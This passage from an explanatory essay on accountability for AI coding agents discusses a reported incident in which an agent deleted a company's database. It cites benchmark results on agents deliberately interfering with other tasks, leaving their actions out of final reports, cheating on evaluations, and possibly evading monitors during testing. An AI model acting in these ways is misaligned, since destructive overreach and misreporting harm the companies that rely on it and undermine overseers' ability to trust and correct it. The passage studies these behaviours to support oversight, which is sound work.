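An agent can't compensate a customer or lose its job, so people and companies bear the losses it causes, and they may disagree about how to share them. After the PocketOS deletion, Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that the founder blamed both the coding agent and Railway's infrastructure. The logged delete request proves what happened, but how to divide the blame between the company that stored the token, the companies that supplied the agent and the company that accepted the request depends on their contracts and on the law. A better model would cause fewer losses, but the parties would still have to settle who pays for the remaining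 ones.

A rule can even make the division of blame less fair. Because R4 requires a person's approval, people may blame the developer who gave it when a loss follows. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If most people would have approved the same prompt, the person who designed the prompt or left the account with so much access deserves at least as much scrutiny as the developer.

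A team still needs rules before it can hold anyone accountable. Without R4, the shop couldn't tell whether an unapproved deletion was a lapse or an ordinary decision that turned out badly. The rule lets a reviewer identify the lapse in the record, even when the agent omits it from its report. Reviewers need the record because in 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

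The shop can also make a named person responsible for each rule before anything goes wrong. One person owns the agent's database account, another approves migrations, and a third reads every deletion under R4. If the account turns out to have too much access, it is clear who should have restricted it. A rule can be worth having even if it often fails. The one-sentence request in *ClashBench* prevented about one in eight of the harmful takeovers, and adding it took almost no effort.

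### Signs that the limits are shrinking

Better scores on today's benchmarks would be weak evidence that agents have become more careful with other people's work, because developers can train models on published cases. Researchers would need new cases, written after a model's release, that involve harms no rule in the agent's context mentions. Agents would have to interfere less often in these cases and still complete as many ordinary tasks as before. More capable models don't necessarily interfere less. In Claude Code, Qwen3.8-Max deliberately interfered with another task in 70.2% of *ClashBench* runs, compared with 61.4% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol interfered less often than GPT-5.5, but still did so in 58.7% of runs.

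To show progress on conflicting rules, agents would have to report conflicts without a special instruction far more often than the 2.92% that Laddha and colleagues found. They would also have to avoid filing many false reports about compatible rules. For ordinary project rules, Dang and colleagues provide a baseline of 7.7 broken rules out of 22.6 applicable ones, on average, in runs that fixed the bug.

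If a model stopped cheating, METR would get the same time horizon estimate whether it counted cheating runs as failures, discarded them or counted them as successes. The gap between the 11.3-hour and 270-hour estimates is therefore a rough measure of the problem, and it should narrow as models become more honest. More honest models should also cheat less on impossible tasks when instructions are loose, which matters because a team can't write a strict warning for every faulty test.

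All these improvements would have to appear in ordinary sessions as well as in tests. METR says that conventional testing before release can't confirm that a model isn't just evading its monitors, because this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Researchers could compare an agent's violation rate on test tasks with its rate in a random sample of real sessions involving similar work. If violations fell in the tests but stayed level in the real sessions, the tests would have become less informative, and the team would have no reason to relax its controls.
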